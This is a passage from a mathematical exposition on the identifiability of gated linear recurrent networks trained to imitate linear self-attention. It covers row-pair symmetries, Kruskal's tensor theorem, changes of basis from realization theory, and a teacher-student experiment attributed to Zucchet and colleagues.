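and both matrices give 20 at $x=(2,1)$. Exchanging the rows transposes the outer product, which leaves the symmetric part alone. Paired rescaling does not change even the outer product.

The function also determines the symmetric part of each kernel, because the diagonal entries are the coefficients of the squares $x_k^2$ and the off-diagonal entries are half the coefficients of the mixed terms. Two settings of $A$, $B$ and $D$ therefore compute the same function of $x$ exactly when the symmetric parts of all their kernels agree. Finding the equivalence class of a gate means finding every way to build its list of symmetric matrices, one for each output, from $n$ row pairs.

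This criterion assumes that $x$ can vary in every direction, but hidden states sometimes can't. In the plain construction for four-dimensional inputs, the sixteen memory neurons hold the entries of $W_V\big(\sum x_{t'}x_{t'}^\top\big)W_K^\top$, which depend on only ten numbers. With the four query neurons included, the twenty hidden values span at most fourteen dimensions. Two output gates whose rows differ only by vectors orthogonal to this space give identical outputs, even when their kernels differ. The symmetric construction with fourteen neurons doesn't have this freedom when the teacher's matrices are invertible.

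### Merging row pairs

Suppose a gate computes $x_1^2-x_2^2$ with two pairs. In one pair both rows read $x_1$, in the other both read $x_2$, and the readout weights are 1 and −1. Because

$$x_1^2-x_2^2=(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2),$$

one pair with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) does the same work.

For a single output, the eigenvalues of the kernel's symmetric part determine how few row pairs can remain after merging. Along suitable perpendicular directions, the quadratic form is a sum of squares with the eigenvalues as coefficients. One row pair contributes a matrix with the eigenvalues $\tfrac12(a\cdot b\pm|a||b|)$ and zeros, so it has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A sum of $n$ such matrices has at most $n$ of each sign. Conversely, the identity above combines a positive square and a negative one into one row pair. The smallest number of pairs is therefore the larger of the number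 of positive eigenvalues and the number of negative ones. The form $x_1^2+x_2^2$ has two positive eigenvalues, so it needs two pairs if the weights are real.

Pairs that share a factor can also merge, as in

$$2x_1x_2+3x_1x_3=x_1(2x_2+3x_3).$$

With several outputs, this works only if the two products' columns in $D$ are proportional. Zucchet and colleagues found this in their trained student, where three pairs together acted as one.

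If the columns aren't proportional, the number of pairs stays the same, but their contents can still change. Suppose the outputs are $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$. A gate could instead compute $x_1(x_2+x_3)$ and $x_1(x_2-x_3)$, and the readout could recover the original outputs by taking half their sum and half their difference. Any other invertible mixture of $x_2$ and $x_3$ would also work.

The plain construction for attention has many freedoms of this kind. Each query entry multiplies $d$ memory neurons, and the readout sends the products to $d$ outputs. An invertible $d\times d$ matrix can mix the memory rows in each of these $d$ groups, which gives $d^3$ continuous degrees of freedom. For $d=4$ that is 64, of which only 16 are rescalings of whole products.

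### Kruskal's condition

Merging and mixing depend on coincidences between rows, so we might hope that a gate without such coincidences has essentially unique rows. Theorems about tensors can sometimes establish this. A tensor, in the sense needed here, is a three-dimensional table of numbers, and the gate and its linear map define one with the entries

$$T_{ik\ell}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_{ij}\,a_{jk}\,b_{j\ell}.$$

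Each row pair contributes the outer product of three vectors, $d_j$, $a_j$ and $b_j$. A tensor decomposition expresses a table as a sum of such terms, usually as few as possible. If the two branches take separate input vectors, the function determines $T$ completely. This is the case for the constructed output gates for attention, where one branch receives memory neurons and the other receives query neurons.

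The analogous problem for matrices has no unique answer, because a matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of outer products in many different ways (Rhodes 2009, *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*). Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that the answer for tensors can be essentially unique. His condition uses what is now called the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors, the largest $k$ such that every $k$ of them are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2. Replacing (1, 1) with (2, 0) leaves the ordinary rank at 2 but lowers the Kruskal rank to 1, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) are proportional.

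Let $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_D$ be the Kruskal ranks of the vectors $a_j$, $b_j$ and $d_j$. Kruskal's theorem states that if

$$k_A+k_B+k_D\ge 2n+2,$$

then every decomposition of $T$ into $n$ terms is the same, apart from reordering the terms and rescaling the three vectors in each by factors whose product is 1. Two of those three factors are free, and they correspond to the paired rescaling and the rescaling of a whole product. The condition also guarantees that fewer than $n$ terms can't produce $T$, as the version of the theorem in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) makes explicit. A gate with three pairs satisfies it if the three vectors in each of the lists are linearly independent, because $3+3+3$ exceeds the required 8.

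The condition fails for the output gate that uses ten products to multiply a symmetric $4\times4$ matrix by a query. The memory neurons hold ten numbers, and the query and the output have four entries each. A Kruskal rank can't exceed the length of the vectors, so the three ranks sum to at most $10+4+4=18$, but the condition requires 22. The ten-product method reaches only 14, because its query factors include $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_1+q_2$, and its readout columns have the same kind of dependence. The condition also fails for every other $d\ge2$. At $d=2$, the sum is at most 7 and the condition requires 8.

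Rows can still be unique when Kruskal's condition fails. A single row pair has Kruskal ranks 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3 where the condition requires 4, yet we have seen that its rows are unique up to exchange and rescaling. Rhodes notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives a criterion, based on ordinary ranks, that can certify uniqueness in cases where Kruskal's condition fails. We need a direct argument to determine whether the ten-product gate's rows are unique.

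### Ten products in another basis

The gate has to compute $Sq$, where $S$ is the symmetric matrix in the memory neurons and $q$ is the query. Choose any invertible matrix $G$ and define

$$S'=GSG^\top,\qquad q'=G^{-\top}q.$$

The new matrix $S'$ is also symmetric, and $S'q'=GSG^\top G^{-\top}q=GSq$. We can therefore apply the ten-product method to $S'$ and $q'$ and multiply the result by $G^{-1}$ to get $Sq$. The hidden neurons still hold $S$ and $q$. Each entry of $S'$ is a linear combination of the entries of $S$, so the rows of the output gate can compute it, and the readout weights include the factor $G^{-1}$.

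Take the earlier example with three products, and add a change of basis $G$:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&7\end{pmatrix},\quad q=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Original basis | New basis |
|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | $S_{12}(q_1+q_2)=6$ | $(2S_{11}+S_{12})(q_1-q_2)=-8$ |
| $P_2$ | $(S_{11}-S_{12})\,q_1=1$ | $-(S_{11}+S_{12})(q_1-2q_2)=15$ |
| $P_3$ | $(S_{22}-S_{12})\,q_2=10$ | $(2S_{11}+3S_{12}+S_{22})\,q_2=38$ |
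| First output | $P_1+P_2=7$ | $P_1+P_2=7$ |
| Second output | $P_1+P_3=16$ | $P_3-P_1-2P_2=16$ |

The query factors are $q_1+q_2$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ in the first column, and $q_1-q_2$, $q_1-2q_2$ and $q_2$ in the second. No exchange, reordering or rescaling turns one set into the other, so the rows are not unique.

At $d=4$, $G$ has sixteen entries. Multiplying all of $G$ by a constant only rescales the products, but the other fifteen directions give new rows, because a change of basis preserves the directions of all ten query factors, $q_i$ and $q_i+q_j$, only if it is a multiple of the identity. Together with the twenty rescalings, the 320 weights of the minimal output gate and its readout therefore have at least 35 continuous freedoms. Ten is the smallest possible number of products here, so the freedom does not come from spare rows. In work on ReLU networks, Zhao and colleagues use the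 term "hidden symmetries" for equivalences like this, which go beyond reordering and rescaling.

### A gate whose rows are unique

Because both branches of a general gate read the same vector, the function fixes only the symmetric parts of the kernels, and different tensors can give the same function. Kruskal's theorem can show that a tensor has only one decomposition, but that doesn't rule out decompositions of other tensors that give the same function. The four changes in the table are still the only ones if the $n$ columns of $D$ are linearly independent and the $2n$ rows $a_1,b_1,\dots,a_n,b_n$ are too.

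To prove this, suppose another gate with $n$ pairs gives the same outputs. Because the columns of $D$ are independent, each of the original $n$ products is a combination of the outputs, and therefore of the new products. There are only $n$ new products, so each must in turn be a combination of the original ones. A combination that involves $k$ of the original products has a symmetric matrix of rank $2k$, because the rows are independent, but the matrix of a single product has rank at most two. So every new product is a multiple of exactly one original product, and unique factorization determines its rows up to exchange and rescaling.

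The outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ are an example with two pairs. The requirement is strict because the gate needs at least as many outputs as products and at least twice as many inputs as products. The attention gate doesn't meet it, since it has ten products and only four outputs.

*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) studies a more general problem that includes this one. Each term combines a vector with a matrix of rank $L$, and a gate row pair with two different directions is the case $L=2$. The paper gives conditions for uniqueness that can hold even when none of the lists of vectors is linearly independent. An eigenvalue computation finds the terms under these conditions, so a gate that meets the conditions would have rows that are unique and practical to recover from its kernels.

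### Networks that raise neurons to a power

The most developed uniqueness theory concerns polynomial networks, in which each hidden neuron raises a linear expression to a fixed power $r$. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) treats a network with one hidden layer, $W_2(W_1x)^r$, as a tensor in which the same factor $W_1$ appears $r$ times. Much as in ReLU networks, neurons can be reordered or rescaled without changing the output, but here multiplying a row of $W_1$ by $\alpha$ requires multiplying the matching column of $W_2$ by $\alpha^{-r}$. Each neuron therefore has one continuous freedom, compared with two for a gate row pair.

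From Kruskal's theorem they derive a sufficient condition for these to be the only freedoms. With $d_0$ inputs, $d_1\ge2$ neurons and $d_2$ outputs, almost all weights are unique in this sense if

$$r\ge\frac{2d_1-\min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1)-1}.$$

Four inputs and four squaring neurons satisfy it with two outputs, where the right-hand side is 2, but not with one, where it is 7/3. The single-output case really is different. For instance,

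$$x_1^2+x_2^2=(0.6x_1+0.8x_2)^2+(0.8x_1-0.6x_2)^2,$$

and every other rotation works too. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, list single-output sums of squares with fewer neurons than inputs among the exceptional cases in which the functions have fewer dimensions than the usual count predicts.

Usevich and colleagues prove a weaker property for deeper networks. If the layer widths never increase and there are at least two neurons in every layer and two outputs, almost all weights have only finitely many alternatives that give the same output, apart from reordering and rescaling. This holds even when the activation is squaring. Massarenti and Mella rule out these remaining alternatives for networks with at least two outputs, but they require the power in each hidden layer to be at least 2w − 1, where w is the layer's width. They also assume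 at least two neurons per layer, so the power must be at least 3 and their theorem doesn't cover squaring networks.

None of these results transfers directly to gates. A row pair does equal a difference of two squares,

$$(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)=\tfrac14\big((a+b)\cdot x\big)^2-\tfrac14\big((a-b)\cdot x\big)^2,$$

but the two squaring neurons then have proportional readout columns, which is exactly the kind of special case that a theorem about almost all weights leaves out. The underlying Kruskal condition can't hold for such a network either. It would need $2(k-1)\ge4n-1$, where $k$ is the Kruskal rank of the $2n$ rows and hence at most $2n$. This is as it should be, because paired rescaling changes the two squares without changing their difference.

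A network's weights can fail to be unique even when each layer's weights are unique on their own. This matters for the recurrent network because it has two gates in succession. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two layers of squares. One network computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and squares both. Another computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, squares both, and subtracts the second result from the first to get $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. The two networks have identical outputs, and each pair of successive weight matrices is unique by itself, but no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other.

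Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, rule out some of these changes. In *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) prove that for networks with skip connections and layers of squares without constant terms, almost all weights are unique up to the sign of each row. Reordering or rescaling the rows changes the output because the added input has a fixed order and scale, and no separate matrix follows to compensate. Flipping a row's sign has no effect because the square stays the same. By the same reasoning, a gate of the form $x+(Ax)\odot(Bx)$ would keep the row exchange and the paired rescaling but lose the other two changes in the table.

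Usevich and colleagues also prove that adding one neuron to any hidden layer destroys uniqueness. They give the new neuron incoming weights of zero, so its outgoing weights can take any values. The same holds for gates. A spare pair's readout column can also be set to zero, which leaves both of its rows free to take any values. Each of the 87 products that Zucchet and colleagues pruned from their student's output gate has two rows of 100 weights. With the readout columns at zero, the 17,400 weights in these rows, out of the student's 21,500 parameters, could take any values without affecting the output.

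## How can a change of basis in the hidden state be undone at the readout?

Exchanging or rescaling a gate's rows changes only the order and scale of the values that the hidden neurons hold. A change of basis makes the neurons hold mixtures of those values. For example, two neurons that hold 3 and 5 could hold 8 and 5 instead, as long as every later weight that multiplied the 3 now multiplies the difference between the two new values.

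### The fact from linear systems

Leave the gates out for a moment and take a purely linear recurrence with constant matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$:

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t.$$

Choose any invertible matrix $P$ and store $h'_t=Ph_t$ instead of $h_t$. Substituting $h_t=P^{-1}h'_t$ gives

$$h'_t=PAP^{-1}h'_{t-1}+PBu_t,\qquad y_t=CP^{-1}h'_t.$$

$(A,B,C)$ and $(PAP^{-1},PB,CP^{-1})$ have the same input-output behaviour. An input affects the output $k$ steps later through the matrix $CA^kB$, and this matrix is the same for both because $P$ cancels in $CP^{-1}(PAP^{-1})^kPB = CA^kB$.

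This replacement is a similarity transformation. It comes from realization theory, the branch of control theory that studies which systems could have produced a given response. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, traces the subject to two papers of the early 1960s. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed a series of errors in the control literature on descriptions that relate only inputs to outputs and can miss part of a system's internal behaviour. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, pointed out that inputs and outputs are physical quantities but nobody can measure the state directly, so its coordinates are arbitrary.

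Kalman also stated the converse that a constant change of basis turns one constant linear system into another if the two have the same response and both are minimal, meaning they use the fewest possible state variables. De Schutter gives the discrete-time version, in which the change-of-basis matrix $P$ is unique. A minimal linear system with $n$ state variables therefore has exactly $n^2$ continuous degrees of freedom that leave its response unchanged.

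The converse fails for systems that aren't minimal, because the response determines only the part of a system that the inputs can reach and the outputs depend on. The hidden neurons that Zucchet and colleagues pruned from their student lie outside this part.

Restrictions on the matrices reduce the freedom to change basis. *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology* (Barraquand and Gibaud, 2025) examines a model of a lapwing population whose two state variables are the numbers of juvenile and adult birds. Most entries of its matrices are fixed or tied to one another, so no continuous change of basis is possible. The observations determine every parameter except annual productivity and first-year survival, which affect the model only through their product.

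The gated network also restricts $P$, because its recurrence must stay diagonal and each hidden neuron must receive a single product from the input gate. The output gate adds no restriction, since its rows can take any linear combination of hidden neurons. To undo the change of basis, we replace $W^{\text{out}}_{\text{m}}$ with $W^{\text{out}}_{\text{m}}P^{-1}$ and $W^{\text{out}}_{\text{x}}$ with $W^{\text{out}}_{\text{x}}P^{-1}$, and leave the final matrix $D$ unchanged. When Zucchet and colleagues describe "reading out" neurons through an inverse matrix, they mean these rows of the output gate.

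### Equal and unequal decay factors

Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of decay factors. The new recurrence matrix $\Lambda'=P\Lambda P^{-1}$ has to be diagonal too, so $P\Lambda=\Lambda'P$. Entry by entry, this says

$$P_{ij}\,\lambda_j=\lambda'_i\,P_{ij}.$$

So $P_{ij}$ can be nonzero only if new neuron $i$ has the same decay factor as old neuron $j$. If the old factors are all different, each new neuron can depend on only one old neuron, so $P$ can only reorder and rescale the neurons. If several neurons share a factor, $P$ can mix them freely.

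Neurons with unequal decay factors can't be mixed, because the decay of their sum depends on how it is split between them. Suppose one neuron has a factor of 1, another has a factor of 0.5, and a new neuron is to hold their sum. Without further input, values of 4 and 2 become 4 and 1, so the sum falls from 6 to 5. Values of 2 and 4 become 2 and 2, so the sum falls from 6 to 4. No single decay factor for the new neuron can produce both results. If both neurons had a factor of 0.5, the sum would always fall from 6 to 3.

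The symmetry is exact only if the factors are exactly equal. After 100 steps, a neuron with a factor of 0.99 has kept only 37% of its value, while one with a factor of 1 has kept all of it.

For linear systems with a single input and distinct decay rates, Kalman describes how we can rescale the state variables so that every input weight is 1, which leaves only their order free. For shared rates, he cites Gilbert's theorem that the response determines one matrix for each rate, the product $HG$ of the output weights $H$ and the input weights $G$ of the variables with that rate. Since $HG=(HM^{-1})(MG)$ for any invertible $M$, the response doesn't determine $H$ and $G$ separately.

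In a student with ten memory neurons and four query neurons, $P$ consists of a $10\times10$ block and a $4\times4$ block, so it has 116 free entries, compared with 14 if all the decay factors were different. The restriction to single products applies to the first block but not the second.

### The query neurons

A query neuron receives a linear function of the input, multiplied by the constant 1. Any linear combination of such functions is also linear, so the input gate can produce it with one row pair. Replacing $W_Q$ with $PW_Q$ therefore works for every invertible $d\times d$ matrix $P$, and the neurons then hold $Pq$ instead of the query $q$.

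In the plain construction for $d=2$, the query columns of $W^{\text{out}}_{\text{m}}$ contain the identity matrix twice, one copy above the other. With

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

both copies have to change:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\\1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

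Zucchet and colleagues write the new block as $\text{repeat}(P^{-1},d)$, which means $d$ copies of $P^{-1}$ stacked vertically.

In the earlier example, the memory neurons hold 3, 2, 5 and 7, the query is (1, 2) and the output is (7, 19). After the change of basis, the query neurons hold (3, 2). The first copy of $P^{-1}$ turns this back into (1, 2) for multiplication by 3 and 2, and the second copy does the same for multiplication by 5 and 7. If we used only the first copy, the second output would be $5\cdot3+7\cdot2=29$ instead of 19.

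The copies are necessary because each query entry multiplies $d$ different memory neurons, one in each row of the stored matrix. The correction has to come before the multiplication, and $D$ acts after it. To turn $5\cdot3$ into $5\cdot1$, $D$ would have to subtract $5\cdot2$, which is not among the gate's products. $D$ could compensate for a rescaling of the query entries but not for any mixing of them. In the more compact symmetric construction, the output gate's rows compute sums such as $q_1+q_2$, so there are no identity blocks to replace, but the general rule of multiplying the query part of every row by $P^{-1}$ still holds.

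There is another way to undo the same change, which leaves the output gate alone. If we also replace $W_K$ by $P^{-\top}W_K$, the memory neurons store $SP^{-1}$ in place of $S$, and $(SP^{-1})(Pq)=Sq$. In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\5&7\end{pmatrix}P^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\5&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying this by (3, 2) gives (7, 19) with the original identity blocks. This is the attention layer's own freedom to change keys and queries together. The side-gated variant has no query neurons, so mixing the query entries there requires a change to the memory neurons.

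### The memory neurons

Each input to a memory neuron is a product of two linear expressions, and the neuron sums these inputs. A linear combination of such products, like $x_1^2+x_2^2$, usually can't be written as a single product of two linear expressions. A change of basis among memory neurons is therefore possible only if every new neuron's input can still be written that way.

For $d=2$, a network can carry all the information in $\sum xx^\top$ by storing the sums of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. It can instead store the sums of $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $(x_1+x_2)^2$. For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, −1), the neurons hold the following values.

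| Input | $x_1^2$ | $x_2^2$ | $(x_1+x_2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| (3, −1) | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 13 |

The sum of $x_1x_2$ is $2-3=-1$. No neuron holds it any more, but the output gate can recover it as

$$\tfrac12(13-10-5)=-1.$$

An output-gate row that had weight 1 on the $x_1x_2$ neuron now has weights −½, −½ and ½ on the three new neurons.

Each new input must factor, and the new inputs must be linearly independent. A single row pair can compute $x_1^2-x_2^2$, but storing it alongside $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ would add no information, since it is their difference, and the network would lose the sum of $x_1x_2$.

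The restriction to products becomes tighter as the dimension grows. For $d=2$, the mixture $\alpha x_1^2+\beta x_1x_2+\gamma x_2^2$ factors whenever $\beta^2\ge4\alpha\gamma$, so the allowed mixtures still form a three-dimensional region. For $d=4$ there are ten independent quadratic terms, but a product of two linear expressions has only seven degrees of freedom, because its two rows have eight entries and multiplying one row by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged. The choice of basis for the ten memory neurons therefore has 70 continuous degrees of freedom, rather than the 100 it would have if every mixture were allowed.

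### Almost any input weights will do

These freedoms imply a result that Zucchet and colleagues don't state explicitly. Suppose a student has $d(d+1)/2$ memory neurons and $d$ query neurons, and we draw their input weights at random, except for the zeros that keep the memory inputs purely quadratic and the query inputs linear. Then, with probability one, there are output weights that make the student compute the teacher's function exactly.

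To prove this, let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the rows that feed memory neuron $j$. The neuron's value is a linear combination of the $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries of $\sum xx^\top$, with coefficients that depend only on $a_j$ and $b_j$. These coefficients form row $j$ of a square matrix $M$. If $M$ is invertible, the output gate can recover every entry of $\sum xx^\top$ through $M^{-1}$.

The determinant of $M$ is a polynomial in the entries of the rows. It isn't zero everywhere, because choosing the products $x_ix_j$ with $i\le j$ makes $M$ the identity. Such a polynomial vanishes only on a set of measure zero, so random rows almost surely give an invertible $M$. By the same argument, the matrix $R$ of the query neurons' rows is almost surely invertible. The query part of the output gate then uses $W_K^\top W_QR^{-1}$, and $D$ includes the multiplication by $W_V$.

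We can check this for $d=2$ with rows picked without regard to any teacher:

| Hidden neuron | Input | Value after (1, 2) and (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | $(x_1+2x_2)(3x_1-x_2)$ | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| $m_2$ | $(2x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| $m_3$ | $x_1(2x_1+3x_2)$ | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| $r_1$ | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| $r_2$ | $x_1+2x_2$ | 1 |

Let the teacher have

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K^\top W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

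At the second step, its output is

$$W_V\begin{pmatrix}10&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}=W_V\begin{pmatrix}21\\-7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}42\\14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The student needs three products in its output gate:

| Memory factor | Query factor | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $-5m_1-10m_2+18m_3=11$ | $r_1=2$ | 22 |
| $2m_1+4m_2-7m_3=-1$ | $r_2=1$ | −1 |
| $-2m_1-3m_2+6m_3=6$ | $r_2-r_1=-1$ | −6 |

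The readout with rows (2, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1) gives $44-2=42$ and $22-2-6=14$. The agreement holds for every input sequence because the memory factors always equal $S_{11}-S_{12}$, $S_{12}$ and $S_{22}-S_{12}$, where $S=\sum xx^\top$.

For a different teacher, we would change the query factors and the readout, but the input gate could keep the same weights because the teacher's $W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect only the output gate and $D$. Someone who examined only the student's input gate would therefore learn nothing about which teacher the student imitates.

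Every minimal student of a full-rank teacher with decay factors of 0 and 1 has this form. At $d=4$, its ten memory neurons have to determine the ten independent entries of $\sum xx^\top$, so they cannot also store anything else, such as a running sum of $x_1$, and their weights on the constant 1 must be zero. The four query neurons are likewise just enough to determine the current input. The hidden states of any two such students therefore differ only by a fixed change of basis. Kalman's theorem would suggest this result, although it does not cover gates.

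The symmetric construction at $d=4$ has 474 parameters. Its input gate has 140 weights, of which 40 must be zero and 100 can take almost any values. With the hidden neurons fixed, the output gate and readout add at least 35 degrees of freedom. The equivalence class therefore has at least 135 dimensions, while rescaling alone accounts for 48.

The argument shows that suitable output weights exist, but they may be very large. If the third neuron stored $(x_1+0.01x_2)^2$ instead of $(x_1+x_2)^2$, it would hold 9.9805 after the same two inputs. The gate would have to compute

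$$\frac{9.9805-10-0.0001\cdot5}{0.02}=-1,$$

and an error of 0.01 in that neuron would become an error of 0.5 in the result. The freedom is thus complete in exact arithmetic but narrower in practice, and it doesn't imply that training picks input weights at random.

### Low-rank teachers

The input weights of a minimal student can reveal more when the teacher has low rank. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with $d=12$ and teacher matrices of rank 6, the smallest sufficient student has 36 memory neurons and 6 query neurons. The output depends on the past only through sums of the form

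$$\sum_{t'\le t}(u\cdot x_{t'})(w\cdot x_{t'}),$$

where $u$ lies in the row space of $W_V$ and $w$ in the column space of $W_K^\top W_Q$. Because these two six-dimensional spaces almost surely share no direction, the sums make up 36 independent numbers, and 36 memory neurons can hold them only if they hold nothing else.

This determines where the input rows can lie. We choose coordinates so that the first space corresponds to $x_1,\dots,x_6$ and the second to $x_7,\dots,x_{12}$. Each neuron's input is then a linear combination of products of one coordinate from each group. The symmetric matrix of this quadratic form has twice the rank of the $6\times6$ matrix of coefficients. A row pair produces a symmetric matrix of rank at most two, so the coefficient matrix has rank one and the input is a single product $(u\cdot x)(w\cdot x)$. By unique factorization, one row of the pair lies in the row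 space of $W_V$ and the other lies in the column space of $W_K^\top W_Q$, which is the row space of $W_K$ here. Similarly, the query neurons' rows span the row space of $W_Q$.

A random row in twelve dimensions almost never lies in a given six-dimensional subspace, so these input weights contain information about the teacher. Each subspace takes 36 numbers to specify, so all three take 108. The teacher's function has 215 dimensions, because each of the two rank-6 matrices $W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ contributes 108 and the shared scalar removes one. The input weights therefore provide about half of the information needed to specify the function. They don't show which of the first two subspaces belongs to the values and which to the keys, since the rows in a pair are interchangeable. Almost any 36 row pairs within the subspaces would work.

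All this depends on the student having no more neurons than it needs to imitate the teacher. A student with 78 memory neurons and 12 query neurons could imitate the same low-rank teacher with almost any input weights.

### Bases that depend on the input history

So far $P$ has been one constant matrix. If the basis can change from step to step, even the decay factors are no longer uniquely determined. For example, a neuron with factor 0.5 that receives the contributions 2, 8 and 2 has the values 2, 9 and 6.5. A neuron with factor 1 that receives these contributions multiplied by 1, 2 and 4 has the values 2, 18 and 26, and dividing them by 1, 2 and 4 at the readout gives 2, 9 and 6.5 again. The decay has moved from the recurrence into the input and output weights, which now have to change at every step.

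Kalman allowed such time-varying changes of basis but distinguished them from constant ones. In one proof, he built a system whose state changes only in response to input, and put all the time dependence into the input and output matrices. He warned that a time-varying change of basis can alter whether a system is stable. In the example, the effect of an old input gradually fades in the first neuron but never fades in the second.

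Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, studies linear recurrences whose matrices may depend on the inputs. If the update at step $t$ multiplies the state by $A_t$ and the basis is $Q_t$, with $h_t=Q_t\tilde h_t$, the new update matrix is

$$Q_t^{-1}A_tQ_{t-1}.$$

Choosing $Q_t=A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_1$ turns every update matrix into the identity, but this requires every $A_t$ to be invertible. Multiplication by 0 destroys the old value and so isn't invertible, which means this choice can't turn a query neuron into a memory neuron.

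A constant basis can do much less than a history-dependent one. Rochau applies a classical theorem of linear algebra, under which one constant basis makes all the update matrices diagonal exactly when every matrix is diagonalizable and every pair commutes. Suppose one input swaps the two entries of the state and another doubles the first entry. Starting from $(a,b)$, swapping and then doubling gives $(2b,a)$, while doubling and then swapping gives $(b,2a)$. The results differ, so no constant basis makes both operations diagonal, but a history-dependent basis turns both into the identity. The network of Zucchet and colleagues has a single constant update matrix, which is already diagonal.

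The drawback of a history-dependent basis is that the input and output weights may depend on the entire past. Rochau illustrates this with a two-dimensional state that rotates at each step by an angle equal to the current input. The system then adds 1 to the first coordinate, which is also the output. If the basis rotates with the state, the stored coordinates no longer rotate, but the system has to rotate each new contribution backwards by the total angle so far.

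| Input angle | Original state | Output | Contribution in the turning basis | Stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 90° | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 180° | (0, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Rotating the stored pairs forward by 90°, 180° and 360° gives back the original states. But the same input, 90°, contributes (0, −1) at the first step and (−1, 0) at the second, so fixed weights applied only to the current input can't produce both. Rochau proves that a constant change of basis never requires more past inputs than the original system used. Only constant changes of basis are therefore parameter symmetries of the gated recurrent network. A system in a history-dependent basis may give the same outputs and count as a functional recovery, but it is not another setting of the same network's weights.

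## What did training find in practice, and why could its weights be decoded?

Zucchet and colleagues trained a minimal student and decoded most of its structure by inspecting the weights. Training could easily have produced a network in which attention was unrecognisable, because almost any input weights allow a minimal student to copy its teacher.

### The experiment

The teacher was a linear self-attention layer with four-dimensional inputs and random, normally distributed weights. The student was a gated linear recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons and 100 products in its output gate. Both received sequences of 32 input vectors with independent, normally distributed entries, and the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Each sequence appeared only once, so memorising examples could not help. Training ran for 1,000 epochs of 50,000 sequences each, in batches of 64,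 which comes to about 780,000 steps.

The optimizer was AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Weight decay also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The learning rate fell from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ during training, and the weight decay coefficient was $10^{-4}$.

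Weight decay did not apply to the decay factors of the hidden neurons. Zucchet and colleagues kept each factor between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\lambda=\exp(-\exp(\nu))$ and training $\nu$. Weight decay would have pulled $\nu$ towards 0 and therefore $\lambda$ towards $1/e\approx0.37$, away from 0 and 1, the two values that attention needs. The formula reaches those values only in the limit, so a trained factor can equal them only up to rounding.

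### Decoding the weights

After training, many weights in both gates and in the readout were zero. Zucchet and colleagues first removed every neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights were all zero, which leaves the output unchanged. This eliminated 86 of the 100 hidden neurons and 87 of the 100 products before the readout. They then rearranged the gates' rows and reordered the hidden neurons to make any pattern visible.

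Of the 14 remaining hidden neurons, ten were memory neurons with a decay factor of 1, and four were query neurons with a decay factor of 0. The memory neurons had zero weight on the constant input in both gate matrices, so they received purely quadratic functions of the input. The query neurons received linear functions. The symmetric construction has the same number of each type, and the student reached it although it had room for the larger plain construction.

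In 10 of the 13 remaining products, one row had weights only on memory neurons and the other only on query neurons. The other three did not fit this pattern. For each of the four outputs, Zucchet and colleagues summed the three outer products, weighted by their readout weights. The four resulting kernels had rank one and were proportional to one another, so a single row pair could replace the three. The rows of this new pair followed the same pattern as the other ten pairs. Merging raises the loss slightly, but fine-tuning can bring it back down.

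The trained matrices thus had the same pattern of zero and nonzero blocks as the construction, which is a much weaker match than agreement entry by entry.

### Did the student compute the teacher's function?

Zucchet and colleagues report four measurements:

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Training loss | $4.97\times10^{-8}$ |
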